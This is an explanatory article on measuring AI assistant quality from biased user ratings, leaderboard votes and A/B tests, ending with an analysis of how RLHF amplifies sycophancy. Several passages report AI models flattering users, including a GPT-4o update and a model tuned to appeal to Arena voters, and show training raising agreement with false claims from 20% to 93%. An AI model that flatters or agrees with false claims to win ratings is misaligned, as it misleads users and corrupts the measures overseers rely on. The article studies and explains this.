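Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations in a week. 8,000 are about coding, and 90% of them are good. The other 2,000 ask for personal advice, and 60% of them are good. That makes 8,400 good conversations, so the true quality is 84%. Users who rate always give a good conversation a thumbs-up and a bad one a thumbs-down. The team sees the ratings and knows how many conversations each topic had, but it doesn't know the true quality of either topic or the overall figure.

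### Post-stratification

In the simplest case, users rate 1% of coding conversations and 5% of advice conversations, whether they are good or bad.

| | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 72 |
| Advice | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.8% | 180 | 132 |

The raw average is 132 out of 180, or 73%. It is too low because advice makes up 20% of the conversations but 56% of the ratings. Post-stratification estimates quality within each group and then averages the groups by their true share of use:

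0.8 × 72/80 + 0.2 × 60/100 = 0.72 + 0.12 = 84%

With so few ratings, luck would typically move this figure by about 3 points, but it has no bias.

The method assumes that within each topic, good and bad conversations are equally likely to get a rating. Narrower topics make this more plausible, but each has fewer ratings. Statisticians often handle small groups with a hierarchical model, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose a topic has four ratings, one of them positive, and the model counts the overall average of 70% as ten more ratings. The estimate for the topic becomes (1 + 7) / (4 + 10), or 57%, instead of 25%. The estimate for a topic with 400 ratings would hardly change.

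### When dissatisfied users rate more often

Now suppose that dissatisfied users are four times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. In coding, users rate 1% of good conversations and 4% of bad ones. In advice, they rate 2% of good conversations and 8% of bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7,200 | 800 | 72 | 32 | 69% |
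| Advice | 1,200 | 800 | 24 | 64 | 27% |
| All | 8,400 | 1,600 | 96 | 96 | 50% |

The raw average is 50%. Post-stratification gives 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 27%, or 61%, which is still 23 points too low. Post-stratification corrects for the extra ratings from advice conversations, but not for errors in the positive share within each topic.

If the team knows the ratio is four, it can count each thumbs-down as a quarter of a rating. Coding then has 72 positive ratings and the equivalent of 8 negative ones, which gives 90%. Advice has 24 and 16, which gives 60%. Averaging the topics by their share of use gives the true 84%.

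The team has to do this within each topic. If it applies the quarter weights to all ratings together, it gets 96 / (96 + 24), or 80%, because advice users still rate twice as often as coding users with the same opinion.

### What the ratings can't show

The team can't find the ratio of four in its ratings. The table repeats the calculation with other ratios.

| Assumed ratio | Coding | Advice | Overall |
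|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 82% | 43% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% | 87% |
| 8 | 95% | 75% | 91% |

Every row fits the same 96 thumbs-up and 96 thumbs-down exactly. Morandi and Viswanathan point out that each topic has two counts but three unknowns: the share of good conversations and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The formula for the share of positive ratings had the same problem, and dividing the ratings by topic doesn't remove it.

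A more sophisticated statistical model can't remove it either. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that every model in which missingness depends on the missing answers has a counterpart that fits the observed data equally well without that dependence. The two models can still disagree about the missing answers, so a good fit is no evidence that a team has correctly explained why some users don't respond.

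One example is a survey taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would take part in the vote. Staying at home counted as a no, so the quantity to estimate was the share who would both take part and vote yes. Many people answered "don't know" to at least one question.

| Treatment of missing answers | Estimated yes |
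|---|---|
| Use only complete questionnaires | 92.8% |
| Assume they are missing at random | 88.3% or 89.2%, depending on the questions used |
| One model in which missingness depends on the answer | 78.2% |
| Count them all as no, or all as yes | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Result of the vote | 88.5% |

The figure from complete questionnaires is higher than the whole sample would give even if every missing answer were a yes, because it leaves out people who said no to one question and skipped another. Assuming that answers were missing at random worked well here, and the more elaborate model was ten points off, but nobody could have known this from the survey alone. With thumbs ratings, there is more reason to suspect that satisfaction affects who answers, so assuming that ratings are missing at random is riskier.

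The ratio has to come from somewhere else, such as the short random survey described earlier.

Such a survey already gives the team an estimate of quality. The ratings are still useful, mainly because the team can use the ratio to correct them in later weeks without a new survey. This works only while the ratio stays the same, so the team should repeat the survey after it releases a new model or redesigns the button.

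Sampling error also makes the ratio uncertain. With 400 survey answers about coding, the team might know only that the ratio is between about three and five, which corresponds to an overall quality of 80% to 87%.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Both corrections are forms of inverse propensity weighting. A conversation's propensity is its chance of getting a rating, and each rating gets a weight of one divided by that chance.

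| | Ratings | Propensity | Each counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, thumbs-up | 72 | 1% | 100 | 7,200 |
| Coding, thumbs-down | 32 | 4% | 25 | 800 |
| Advice, thumbs-up | 24 | 2% | 50 | 1,200 |
| Advice, thumbs-down | 64 | 8% | 12.5 | 800 |

The weights add up to 10,000 conversations, of which 8,400 are good.

To see why this has no bias, take a single good conversation with propensity *p*. With probability *p* it gets a rating and adds 1/*p* to the count of good conversations. Otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds

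*p* × 1/*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1

which is correct for one good conversation. This holds for any *p* above zero. If one version of the app has no rating button, *p* is zero for its users, and no weight can make up for their missing ratings.

If the team uses an estimate *p̂* that differs from the true propensity *p*, a conversation counts as *p*/*p̂* conversations on average. For example, if the team estimates the propensity for good coding conversations as 2% when it is 1%, each one counts as half a conversation on average.

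Even with correct propensities, chance can produce impossible estimates. If 90 coding users give a thumbs-up instead of 72, the method estimates 10,200 good conversations out of 10,000. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of conversations. In this example, that reduces the typical error from about 9 percentage points to about 2, but adds a small bias that shrinks as ratings accumulate. It also corrects for propensities that are all wrong by the same factor, because the factor cancels. This is why the quarter weights worked within each topic even though they used only the ratio between the response rates.

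### Rare ratings and clipping

Inverse weighting becomes unstable when some conversations almost never get a rating. Suppose another product also has 10,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them take place in an old version of the app that hides the rating button. Half of these 1,000 are good, and users rate only one in 1,000. The other 9,000 take place in the new version, where 90% of conversations are good and users rate 2% of all conversations. The true quality across both versions is 86%.

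If the old version produces one rating, that rating counts as 1,000 conversations. Ignoring random variation in the other ratings, the estimate is 91% if that user clicks thumbs-up and 81% if they click thumbs-down.

Clipping sets a maximum weight. With a maximum of 100 and division by the sum of the weights, the estimate is 90% after a thumbs-up and 89% after a thumbs-down. It is much steadier than the unclipped estimate and misses by three or four points instead of five, but it is too high either way because the old version counts for too little. Over a year of ratings, most of the error in the unclipped estimate would cancel out, while the clipped estimate would stay nearly four points too high. A team that clips should therefore raise the maximum as it collects more ratings.

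*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) similarly shows that, when training recommendation systems, overestimating small propensities can help if it reduces random variation more than it adds bias.

### Clicks and recommendations

In search, the propensity is the chance that a user examines a result. Joachims and colleagues divide each click by this chance. Results without a click add nothing to their estimate, so they don't have to decide whether the user disliked a result or never saw it. Researchers can measure these propensities by randomly swapping the positions of results, but they can't measure the chance of a rating this way, because users decide whether to rate.

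Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film recommendations. They used a statistical model to fill in the missing ratings in a public dataset, so that it had a rating from every user for every film, and then hid about 95% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were 64 times as likely to stay visible as one-star ratings. They compared two sets of predicted ratings, one that gave five stars to some one-star films and another that gave five stars to some four-star films.

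| Average error in stars | All ratings | Visible ratings only | Visible ratings, inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes one-star films for five | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Mistakes four-star films for five | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

People rarely rate films they hate, so predictions that would recommend those films look far better than they should when judged only by the visible ratings. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its propensity (the probability that it would be observed) ranked the predictions correctly, though the researchers knew the true propensities in this test.

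They had to estimate the propensities for the Yahoo! radio data, in which listeners had rated both songs they chose and songs picked at random. They used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely listeners were to rate a song, depending on how many stars they would give it. Training a recommender with the resulting weights cut its mean squared error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. In a simulated coat shop with 290 customers, they estimated propensities from the characteristics of customers and coats, without a random sample, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in many ways, so the lack of a random sample may not explain the smaller gain.

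*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes later methods that train on a large biased dataset and use a small unbiased one to adjust the estimated propensities. It also notes that unbiased ratings are expensive, which is why teams have few of them.

### Doubly robust estimation

A team may also have a model that predicts whether a conversation was good, such as a language model that reads the transcript. It could simply average the predictions over all conversations, but that average would contain any bias in the model. Doubly robust estimation uses the ratings to correct it:

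average prediction + (sum of (rating − prediction) / propensity) / number of conversations

The sum covers only the rated conversations, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

In the week described earlier, coding makes up 80% of conversations and advice 20%, and users rate 1% of coding conversations and 5% of advice conversations, regardless of quality. If the model predicts an 80% chance of a good conversation for coding and 70% for advice, its average prediction is 78%. Judging by the ratings, the prediction is 10 points too low for coding and 10 points too high for advice. Weighting these errors by each topic's share of conversations gives a correction of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, which raises the estimate to 84%.

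The table shows what happens if the team instead assumes that every conversation has the same 1.8% chance of a rating.

| | Correct propensities | 1.8% for every conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 84% | 84% |
| Predictions of 80% and 70% | 84% | 77% |

The method is called doubly robust because only the predictions or the propensities need to be right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that the bias is the average product of the two errors. If predictions are 10 points too high and propensities are about 10% too high everywhere, the bias is only about one point. But when both errors are large, the result can be worse than using the predictions alone, as with the 77% in the table. The estimate also tends to vary less than one from plain inverse weighting, because the large weights multiply prediction errors, which are small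 if the model is good.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) applies the method to AI evaluation. Its predictions draw on a language model that rates answers as a person of a certain age or background might. One test used 300 conversations that people had rated for harmfulness, with simulated bias in who rated what. The 95% confidence intervals from the paper's version contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 32% for a more standard doubly robust method and never for the plain average. In another test, with ratings from 1 to 100 generated by a language model, inverse weighting alone was off by 25 points, while the plain average was off by only 1.3. Propensities are hard to estimate from text, and weighting by badly wrong ones can make an estimate less accurate than the plain average.

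Doubly robust estimation doesn't correct for dissatisfied users rating more often. Guerdan and colleagues assume that among similar people who see similar content, the decision to rate does not depend on the rating. If this is false, the rating model and the propensities can both be wrong in the same way. In the example with the ratio of four, a model trained on the ratings would predict 69% for coding and 27% for advice. Propensities estimated by topic would be 1.3% for coding and 4.4% for advice, whether the conversation was good or bad. The resulting estimate would again be 61%.

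A language model that judges transcripts without learning from the ratings could give better estimates of quality, if it agrees with users. However, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that language-model judges often preferred answers produced without user feedback, even though models resolved 9% to 32% more cases with it. A team can check a judge's scores against a random sample of users' ratings before using it to estimate quality for users who gave no feedback.

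### A test on simulated chat feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether general knowledge about how users respond can replace a survey. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI answers from 1 to 10. They counted answers that scored 7 or more as good, and about 62% did. They used software to group the prompts into 18 topics by meaning, and dropped nearly half of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic.

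A simulation then determined which answers got a rating. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time. Dissatisfied users rated more often, by a factor that varied by topic, up to a set maximum. The simulated users always rated honestly.

The researchers compared several hierarchical models. The most successful one assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with wide margins around both figures. The model made no strong assumption about quality. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

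| Maximum ratio | Raw average | Hierarchical post-stratification | Model with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 36 | 26 | 8 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 13 |

The model with assumed response rates was off by 4 to 13 points. At a maximum ratio of ten, the models with weak assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points. According to the abstract, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points over the whole range, but in the detailed results it was off by only 2.5 points when satisfaction had no effect on who rated. In that case the assumed ratio of 2.5 was wrong, and the correction made the estimate much worse.

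The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times at a maximum ratio of ten. The successful model's 95% interval contained the true quality every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide. Post-stratification gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none of them contained the true quality. Yet it predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the successful model, as expected from the proof by Molenberghs and colleagues.

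This was a favourable test. The assumed 7% is the average of the 2% to 12% the simulation used, and a company would rarely guess so well. About 17% of the simulated conversations got a rating, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real products. GPT-4's scores may also differ from what users would have thought of the answers.

Another weakness in their advice for choosing the assumptions is that they suggest estimating the ratio by dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up, which is correct only if half of all conversations are good. For the coding conversations in the example, this gives 32/72, or 0.44, but the true ratio is 4. They argue that the wide margins allow for such errors if quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider generous. But the deployed system they cite had an estimated quality of 83%. A company that expects most of its conversations to be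 good should get the ratio from a survey instead.

Two of their other suggestions are more useful. A team can compare the corrected estimate with a small set of conversations that people have checked, and it can vary the assumed response rates within plausible limits. If the estimate changes a lot as those rates vary, the ratings don't contain enough information to settle the question.

### Choosing a method

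The right method depends on what the team knows about how ratings come about.

| What the team knows | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction doesn't affect who rates within a topic | Post-stratify by topic |
| The chance of each observation, because the company set or measured it | Use inverse propensity weighting, and clip if some chances are tiny |
| Many recorded characteristics affect who rates, but satisfaction has no further effect | Use doubly robust estimation |
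| Satisfaction affects who rates, and a recent survey gives the ratio | Reweight the thumbs-down within each topic, then post-stratify |
| Satisfaction affects who rates, and the ratio lies within a plausible range | Repeat the calculation at both ends and report the range |
| Nothing about the users who didn't rate | Run a random survey |

With no knowledge of silent users, the range is again too wide to be useful, here from 1% to 99%.

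None of these methods corrects measurement error, so even a perfectly corrected 84% can include answers that satisfied users but were wrong.

A team should report a range whenever its estimate depends on an assumption it can't check. Suppose it will keep a feature only if at least 75% of conversations are good. If the ratio is between three and five, quality is between 80% and 87%, so the team can keep the feature without knowing the ratio more precisely. If the ratio could be anywhere from one to five, quality could be as low as 61%, so the team needs a survey before deciding. It should state the assumed ratios next to the range and give the margin of error separately.

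## Comparing models by user votes and live tests

Often a team only needs to know whether one model is better than another. In a side-by-side vote, a user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. In an A/B test, each user gets only one of two versions, and the team compares the two groups.

Comparisons are less sensitive than absolute ratings to users' changing standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million side-by-side votes on pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet throughout 2024, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share of the votes that named a winner.

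### From votes to a ranking

To turn votes into a ranking, most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 720 of 900.

| | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 6 | 1,311 |
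| B | 1,000 | 760 | 76% | 4 | 1,241 |
| C | 900 | 180 | 20% | 1 | 1,000 |

B has the highest win rate because it mostly faced a weak opponent. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It estimates that A is 1.5 times as strong as B, because A won 60 of their comparisons and B won 40, and that B is four times as strong as C, because B won 720 and C won 180. The model also predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, although the two were never compared.

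Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 10-point lead means winning just 51.4% of the time. A leads B by 70 points, but with only 100 comparisons, luck would typically move that lead by about 35 points.

The prediction for A and C assumes that voters ask the same kinds of questions in every comparison. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models, one of which was much better at one kind of task than at another. When they retired that model halfway through, just as voters switched to the tasks it was good at, the final ranking of the four changed.

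### How Arena collects votes

Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor chooses the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

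Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote, but users can ask a model who made it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes votes from conversations in which users try this, less than 4% of the total. Another filter limits how often the most common prompts count and removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting patterns suggest they choose arbitrarily.

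Each model appears on the left or the right at random, so a preference for one side helps every model equally often. The preference still pulls vote shares slightly toward 50%. If a tenth of voters always chose the left answer, a model that would otherwise get 60% of the votes would get 59%. In practice the effect seems small. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025, in which the left answer won 34% of the time and the right answer 35%.

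In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and the position of the answers mattered more in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to its regression, as it already did for style.

### Correcting for length and formatting

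People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, so it can include style as an extra term:

log-odds that the left model wins = *β*(left) − *β*(right) + *γ* × difference in style

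Here *β* is the logarithm of a model's strength, and *γ* measures how much style affects votes. The length difference is the left answer's length minus the right answer's, divided by the sum of the two lengths. Twenty extra tokens (pieces of words) therefore matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression can separate style from strength because the same model writes longer answers in some comparisons than in others.

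LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists. With the four rescaled to be comparable, *γ* was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each of the others. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model. A model that won 60% of votes with answers that much longer would drop to about 54% once length is corrected for.

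The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models could tie for a rank.

| | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Controlling for style made little difference at the very top, but two small models fell behind much larger ones. In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025, however, it chose the ordinary formula, without style control, for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

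Style control can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality when longer answers also tend to be better. Suppose a model explains each step of a maths problem, which makes its answers longer and more often correct. Voters prefer them because they are correct, but the regression attributes part of the model's success to length. The correction then lowers the model's score for giving useful explanations. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, say the same about positive tone. A large change in rank after style control therefore shows that a model's votes depend on style or on something correlated with it.

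Measuring accuracy separately helps distinguish its effect on votes from the effect of style. Fradkin, Si and Zervas had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then jointly estimated the effects of accuracy and 13 style features. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style still had an effect, and users differed in their preferences for features such as length and tables. These estimates depend on the quality of the accuracy scores. When a second language model scored a sample, its scores fell in the same category as the first model's (low, medium or high) for about 81% of answers. A more direct test would randomly show voters either a short or a long version of the same answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of this kind.

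### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it gave longer and more engaging answers than the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

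*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared the same month. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They examined about two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release and Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Companies could see the scores of their private versions and publish only the best one.

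This gives a company an advantage even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it tests 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high by luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the scores were consistent with each other because their confidence intervals overlapped, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from the difference.

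The two sides disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. Arena is probably right that luck adds little in the long run, but a company that chooses the version best suited to voters' tastes keeps that advantage when new votes come from the same kinds of people. Arena considers this choice useful because it helps companies find their best models.

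Companies also got very different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the researchers' estimate to nearly 39%.

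Access to the data matters because people often ask the same questions. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model, each on a different mixture of data, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
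|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. It still suggests that a company can make its model much better at Arena's questions without making it better in general.

Arena has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it improved the weighting scheme that keeps models with many votes from counting too much. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company could test at once, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that companies may still test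 several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version.

The leaderboard now also shows how uncertain each rank is. Suppose the confidence interval for a model's score runs from 1,440 to 1,460 points. If two models' intervals lie entirely above it and five others overlap it, the model's rank could be anywhere from third to eighth. A team choosing a model should treat all eight models as candidates and test them on its own tasks.

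### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters choose whether to visit the site and whether to vote, so its rankings have the same selection problems as other voluntary feedback. Singh and colleagues describe the users as leaning towards developers. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so the group of people behind the rankings also changes.

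Arena has separate leaderboards for subjects such as law and medicine, and one for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. These are more useful than the overall ranking to a company with specialised customers, but they are based on fewer votes. Users within a category can also differ in taste. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that the best model for the average user was not the best one for 53% of users.

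Researchers can instead recruit voters, which gives them much better control over who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 paid participants, recruited in 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Paid participants may still have different needs from a product's own users.

A team can also run side-by-side votes in its own product, but it should check whether people read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small voting site that ran for four days at an AI conference and online. The organisers counted votes only from people who had had time to read both answers, and removed other votes that looked unreliable. These checks excluded 394 of 1,685 votes, or 23%. Voters passed 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was deliberately off-topic, but spotting an off-topic answer is easy, so passing doesn't show that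 someone compared two good answers carefully.

Careful voters can still choose an answer because it agrees with them or because they miss its errors. They also vote before they have used the answer for anything.

### What random assignment fixes

An A/B test can measure what people do over days or weeks. Because the company assigns users at random, the two groups have similar shares of beginners, Japanese speakers and people who rate generously. Any remaining difference between the groups' members is due to chance and shrinks as the groups grow.

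Random assignment doesn't make the outcome a good measure of quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba that gave some customer service agents an AI assistant. When agents used it, average customer ratings rose by 0.18 on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by about 5 percentage points from 35%. But the share of customers who tried again within three days hardly changed, which suggests that the assistant improved the conversations without solving more problems. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update that flattered users also had positive results.

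Randomisation doesn't equalise response rates either, because users decide whether to rate after they have seen their version. As with the invented Models A and B, a version can then score higher without being better. Suppose two versions each satisfy 80% of users, and 2% of dissatisfied users rate either version. If a warmer tone in the second version raises the response rate of satisfied users from 1% to 1.5%, the positive share of ratings rises from 67% to 75%. The overall response rate also rises, from 1.2% to 1.6%, which could alert the team to the bias. Equal overall response rates would be some reassurance, but they wouldn't rule the bias out, since satisfied users could have become more likely to rate and dissatisfied users less likely.

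### When short and long tests disagree

Early results from a live test can mislead, because users may try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, and because the most active users tend to show up first. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) describes a nine-day test of a new search algorithm at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, with 333,870 participants. The new algorithm was significantly better than the old one during the first four days, but by the end of the test the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Either fading curiosity or the early arrival of active users could explain the change.

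Different measures can also move in opposite directions. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports such a result from an 18-day test of giving an AI assistant a "relational" persona.

| Change compared with the control group | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | +3.4% | +25.4% | +30.4% |
| Total time in sessions | +9.3% | +6.4% | +2.6% |

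After six days, the persona seemed to make people spend more time with the assistant without coming back much more often. In the last six days, they came back much more often but spent little extra time. The evidence that the effect on how often people came back grew is fairly weak, but the decline in the effect on time was statistically significant. Neither measure shows whether people got more help.

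Sometimes an effect reverses over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that switched off some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

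Such reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. The paper cites a review of 200 tests at Netflix in which the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. But companies run few long tests and choose them selectively, so the true rate is uncertain. The experts also said that reversals are more likely in some cases, including changes to content quality. Making an assistant more flattering or less accurate changes the quality of its content, so the Netflix figure is less reassuring for chat.

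### A procedure for an A/B test

Before the test, the team should pick one main measure, such as the share of randomly surveyed users who say their problem was solved. Otherwise it can look through dozens of results and find one that favours the new version by chance. It should also choose a few guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the main measure. These could include error rates and complaints. Meta's tests of its character chatbots, for example, tracked how often answers ignored the user's instructions or arrived as an unformatted wall of text.

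A guardrail needs a limit, for example "errors may rise by at most one percentage point". A test that finds no significant increase doesn't show that the limit was met. If experts find errors in 5% of 500 answers from each version, the new version's true error rate could still be almost three points higher than the old one's. Each guardrail added also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed.

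The team should also work out what score a perfect model would get. Until September 2026, one of Arena's measures for AI agents counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena changed the measure to cover every answer it could judge.

Before looking at the ratings, the team should check the group sizes and then the response rates. If the company assigns users evenly, the two groups should be nearly the same size. WeChat's groups differed by 1,134 people, about twice the typical difference for a test that large, which is unusual but can happen by chance. A difference of several thousand would suggest a fault, such as a version that crashes before the software records the user. If the response rates differ, the team should rely on a random survey with a high response rate in both groups.

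**Tests need to run long enough to see people return.** Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on daily users of social media can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a little over a quarter of it will be visible after two weeks. Even a month is too short to see whether people return to an assistant they use once a month.

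The analysis should include everyone assigned to a version, even people who stop using it. Simionato (2026), who proposes a way to estimate lasting effects from short tests, warns that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet still lose value because users leave. Suppose 50 people use an assistant for 10 minutes a day and another 50 use it for 30 minutes. If half of the light users leave, average use among the remaining users rises from 20 to 23 minutes, although total use falls by an eighth. Meta reports both how many people use its chatbots and how much active users use them, which would reveal this problem.

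**Experts should read a random sample** of rated and unrated conversations from both groups, using the blind review described earlier. If the new version wins on the main measure but the experts find more errors in it, the team should delay the launch and find out why users preferred it.

If the new version passes, the company can **keep a small comparison group after the launch** by leaving a random 1% of users on the old version for several months. This has little downside when the versions are similar, and it is the only step here that could have detected a reversal like Facebook's. The company should end the comparison early if the old version proves harmful.

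## Training a model on user feedback

A company that compares two versions of a model using a biased measure can pick the wrong one. Training on the same measure can create faults that neither version had, because the model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. If flattery raises the score even slightly, the model gradually becomes more flattering.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual procedure favours high scores but also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

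new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(*β* × score) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *β* is the training pressure, which grows as the penalty for moving away gets weaker.

Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims 20% of the time and corrects them the other 80%, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on these choices will score agreeing answers about 0.2 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 55/45. Each unit of *β* then multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45.

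| Training pressure *β* | Share of false claims the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time, but the model ended up agreeing 93% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. At the same pressure, a model that started out agreeing with only 0.1% of false claims would reach about 5%.

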